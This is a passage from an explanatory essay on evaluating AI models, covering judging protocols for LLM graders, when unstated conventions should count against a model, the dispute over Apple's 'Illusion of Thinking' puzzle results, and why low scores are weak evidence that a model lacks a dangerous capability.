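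Written guidelines make human graders more consistent but also introduce their own conventions. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told its graders to reject "December" if the reference was "December 20", while the human graders in *Beyond Case Law* accepted some underspecified answers. A judge that rejects such answers could therefore be correct under the first standard but look too strict under the second.

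### A judging protocol

The following procedure would catch most of these problems:

1. **Write the grading rules first.** They should say which differences are acceptable, such as extra rows or a less precise date, and whether the reference is the only acceptable answer. Check the references before showing them to a judge.
2. **Label a random sample for each model.** Two people grade perhaps 200 answers per model, under the same blind conditions as in the audit of failures and without seeing the judge's verdict. They can mark an answer as unclear.
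3. **Plant answers with known verdicts.** For each legal case, *GPBam* (2026), a German law exam benchmark, gives its judges the reference solution, the solution to another case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. For database queries, the planted wrong answers should include fluent ones with a single wrong property or condition. Keep them out of the specificity estimate, because they may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own mistakes.
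4. **Swap the order.** Run every comparison both ways and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. Single verdicts need a similar check, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias from the order of the score options in a grading prompt. The evaluator can list "incorrect" before "correct" in half of the prompts.
5. **Use two judges from different developers.** Neither should come from the developer of a model under test, if that is possible. People should read the answers on which the judges disagree and a sample of those on which they agree, because the two may share an error.
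6. **Correct each judge's rate for each model.** Report the raw rate, sensitivity, specificity, corrected rate and 95% range, and publish the judge's version, the prompt and the individual verdicts.

If the two judges' corrected rates differ by more than their uncertainty ranges can explain, at least one judge's error rates don't apply to these answers. In that case, more human labels will be more useful than a third judge.

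## When a low score should stand, and how to report it

An evaluator should check that a convention was arbitrary before restoring marks a model lost by not following it. If a user has said that the list of lakes is for a form with four lines, the four-row limit is part of the task and a ten-row answer is wrong.

### Conventions that are part of the task

Many choices that look arbitrary become necessary once other people or programs depend on them. An insurer may reject a claim that carries the wrong billing code. A program that calls `get_depth` will crash if the model named the function `lake_depth`. Suppose a hospital's guidelines count a fall only if staff saw it or found an injury. A model that counts every fall in the notes may be closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but the hospital couldn't compare the model's total with last year's.

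An evaluator can ask whether the task stated the requirement or let the model discover it, whether a competent person with the same materials would have met it, and whether a user needs it:

| Requirement | Stated or discoverable? | Would a competent person meet it? | Does a user need it? | How to count a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rows, because the dataset's makers always kept four | No | No | No | False rejection |
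| Four rows, for a form that nobody mentioned | No | No | Yes | False rejection; state the limit and run again |
| A function name that appears only in hidden tests | No | No | No | False rejection |
| A function name in the documentation supplied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Real error |
| A billing code from a codebook the model can search | Yes | Yes, with training | Yes | Real error |
| An answer in a box, as the prompt asks | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Failure to follow instructions |

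Whether a model can infer an unstated requirement depends on what it can see. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each task's code repository, which let them separate ambiguities that the surrounding code resolves from requirements that nobody could have inferred. If every function in a file returns an empty list when it finds nothing, a programmer adding another would do the same, and so should a model that can read the file. It would be unfair to hold a model to that requirement if it saw only a description of the bug.

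To test whether a competent person would meet the requirement, an evaluator can give the task to someone qualified who hasn't seen the reference answer.

A model that ignores a format the prompt clearly requests has failed to follow instructions, but that failure is little evidence of what it knows about the subject being tested. If a model gets 80% of the answers right and puts only half of those in the required format, the evaluator should report the 80% and the 50% as well as the combined 40%.

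### Apple's puzzles and the reply

A requirement can also be arbitrary for one claim and essential for another. This was the main difficulty in a dispute that began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. The team, at Apple, tested them on four puzzles whose size it could vary:

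- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
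- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list, so a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine disks in Tower of Hanoi and often at only three pairs in River Crossing. Near that point they also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

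Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiments were at fault. The study had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Models also sometimes cut a long list short on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, four models nearly always succeeded, though in too few trials for reliable statistics.

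The objection about impossible puzzles is plainly right, but the one about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens (the units of text a model writes) per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had 64,000. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that the models had to rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks. In the corrected version, he accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how many tokens they have available.

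The program test shows that the models know the method but not much more, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. For the claim that a model knows how to solve the puzzle, the full list of moves is an arbitrary format and a program will do just as well. But the list is needed to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake, because writing it is the procedure being tested.

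Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 for ten. This is good evidence against the length explanation, because a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves.

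### What remained after the repairs

Removing the impossible cases changed the River Crossing result. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with ten attempts at each size. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings. But Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where the Apple team's models had mostly failed. That failure was therefore not common to all reasoning models. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which is the most pairs a boat that size can take across.

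Models still failed at Tower of Hanoi when asked for shorter answers. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini failed consistently from about eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that showed the new position and blocked illegal moves. Both models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution, often because they got stuck in loops. The study ran each setting only once, so the thresholds are approximate.

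Working in single steps can help if the model also has the strategy. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the best strategy in the prompt and showed the model only the current position. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step, low enough for repeated attempts and a vote to correct most mistakes. In Checker Jumping, the errors clustered at a few positions where the model was wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong move. When o4-mini worked out eight moves ahead at disputed positions, the largest puzzle it could solve rose from 11 checkers of each colour to 13. These are failures of execution, as Pushkin and Abbé say, but an experiment that supplies the strategy can't show that the models would have planned well without it.

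Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. With p = 0.995, that is 86% for five disks, 53% for seven, 28% for eight and 0.6% for ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels scrambled so that models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves roughly as it would if small random errors were accumulating.

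Stopping early seems to explain some of the failures. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, used language models to look for remarks that the answer would be too long, a behaviour they call "context anxiety". They found such remarks in 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on Tower of Hanoi and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The Apple paper relied most on the first two models, so Lawsen may have been partly right about them.

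These percentages are very approximate. On 50 responses that people had also labelled, the detector flagged 21% of those that people had cleared and missed 20% of those they had flagged, so the low figures for the newer models could be entirely false alarms. The percentages also include any response in which a model remarked on the length and then made an ordinary mistake. The study itself also has a length problem, because a 12-disk solution takes about 102,000 tokens by its estimate of 25 tokens per move for Claude, and the Claude models could write only 64,000.

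In a more informative experiment from the same study, Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no remarks about length. On seven-disk puzzles, which were not in the training data, the rate of detected remarks fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but the number of puzzles solved rose only from one to two out of 30. For this model, at least, the tendency to remark on length was not the main obstacle.

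Newer models get further before they fail. In the *Lost in Context* tests, o4-mini solved about 61% of the eight-disk puzzles, 22% of the ten-disk puzzles and 4% of the twelve-disk puzzles. These figures are best treated as approximate, because some of the reported accuracies, such as 98%, are impossible with the stated 30 problems per size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable on River Crossing as it got harder. At the fourth difficulty level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse. The paper reports results by level rather than by number of disks, so they cannot be compared directly with those of the earlier studies.

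Their scoring is also too strict in some places and too lenient in others. Utsho and colleagues count an answer that their program can't parse as a "collapse", along with answers the model never finished. Their Checker Jumping scorer, as described, would accept an illegal jump over a checker of the same colour. None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show how well those models perform.

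The River Crossing scores for six or more pairs should never have counted, but the low Tower of Hanoi scores should stand. They are evidence that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure without tools, which is a narrower conclusion than the Apple paper's. An artefact explanation needs as much testing as the claim it is meant to rebut, and it may explain very little. In Lyu's study of answer extraction, the 32-billion-parameter pair kept nearly all of its gain under a better extractor, and stating conventions to Jev recovered only 2.5 points on average.

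### When a low score is used as evidence of safety

If a company is choosing a product, a score that is too low may lead it to reject a good model. If a developer is arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, the same error makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose the developer will add safeguards if a model scores at least 50% on a set of hacking tasks. If the scoring has a false-rejection rate of 0.40 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.05, a model that solves 60% of the tasks scores only 38%.

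The formula for correcting a judge's verdicts works for any scorer that marks each answer as either right or wrong. If a model scores 0.38, the scorer accepts 5% of wrong answers (a = 0.05), and the evaluator can show that it rejects no more than 10% of correct ones (r ≤ 0.10), then the model's true success rate is at most 0.39. If r could be as high as 0.50, the true rate could be as high as 0.73. A low score therefore rules out a dangerous ability only if the evaluator also has an upper limit on r.

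OpenAI uses evaluation results to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. Errors in coding benchmarks can make scores too low or too high. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incorrect solutions, because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient.

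Format mismatches deserve even less weight in a safety assessment, since they would not stop someone who wanted to misuse the model. That person can read an answer outside the required box or delete a stray sentence before running code. An evaluator should still keep any requirement that the harmful task itself imposes, such as that the code works.

METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's Beth Barnes describes an evaluation as a protocol and not just a dataset. Under this protocol, the evaluator first removes spurious failures on a development set of practice tasks kept separate from the test, and only then runs the test.

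METR's guidelines (2024) allow two ways to handle obstacles. Evaluators can correct them whenever they occur, even during the test. Or they can make a reasonable effort to fix them on the development set, covering at least the five most important types, and then count any that remain in the test as real.

METR's *autonomy evals guide* says that correcting failures during the test makes the evaluator less likely to miss an ability the model could easily have shown. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do the whole procedure within a month, but acknowledges that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. The person correcting an output may also supply part of the answer, which would overstate the model's ability. Overestimating ability is usually the better mistake when the claim is that a model is safe, but not when the claim is that it is useful, so the evaluator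 should publish the scores with and without corrections.

Fixing problems only on the development set prevents the evaluator from adjusting the prompt to the test questions. It also sets a point after which the evaluator can no longer explain failures away. Otherwise someone could call every failure spurious, and no score could ever count as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### A report for one invented model

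Take the model from the audit of failures, which passed 600 of 1,000 lake questions, and suppose that it had no training on the benchmark. After all the checks, its evaluator could publish this table:

| Measure | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60.0% of 1,000 questions (95% range 57% to 63%) | How often the answers match this benchmark's references |
| Extraction rate | 97.0%; 20 of the 30 unread outputs contained a correct answer | Missed answers cost the model 2 points |
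| Sorted failures | Of 100 sampled: 70 real errors, 9 unstated conventions, 21 other false rejections | Most of the failures stand |
| Score with the conventions stated | 63.1%; unrelated text of the same length gave 60.2% | Stating the conventions recovers about 3 points |
| Following a stated limit | 111 of 120 answers had the four rows requested | The model usually keeps to a limit when told |
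| Score on new content | 54.8% of 500 river questions by the same makers, conventions stated (50% to 59%) | How well the result carries over to another subject |
| Judged correctness | The judge accepted 71%; sensitivity 0.96 (129 of 134), specificity 0.80 (53 of 66); corrected rate 67% (61% to 73%) | A competent user would accept about two thirds of the answers |

The report should also name the model's version and link to the stored outputs, prompts and scoring programs.

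The evaluator could write that the model answers about two thirds of the lake questions acceptably, and that the benchmark understated this by about 7 points. Its answers to the other third are wrong, and no change to the scorer would make them right. The judged rate is close to the 67.2% from the audit, although this is weaker confirmation if the same people labelled both samples.

The row on new content needs the most care. With the conventions stated, the model scored about 8 points lower on rivers than on lakes, with a range of about 3 to 14. The same people wrote both sets, so a difference in conventions is unlikely to explain the gap. But the river questions may be harder, or the model may have already seen the lake questions. The result doesn't show how the model would do on questions written by other people.

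Which figure to quote depends on the claim. For a customer who needs at least 60% of the answers to be right, the corrected range is some reassurance because it starts at 61%. But suppose the questions tested a dangerous ability and the developer had set a limit of 70%. The raw score of 60% and the corrected rate of 67% are both below the limit, but the range extends to 73%, so the developer couldn't use this result to claim that the model was below the limit.
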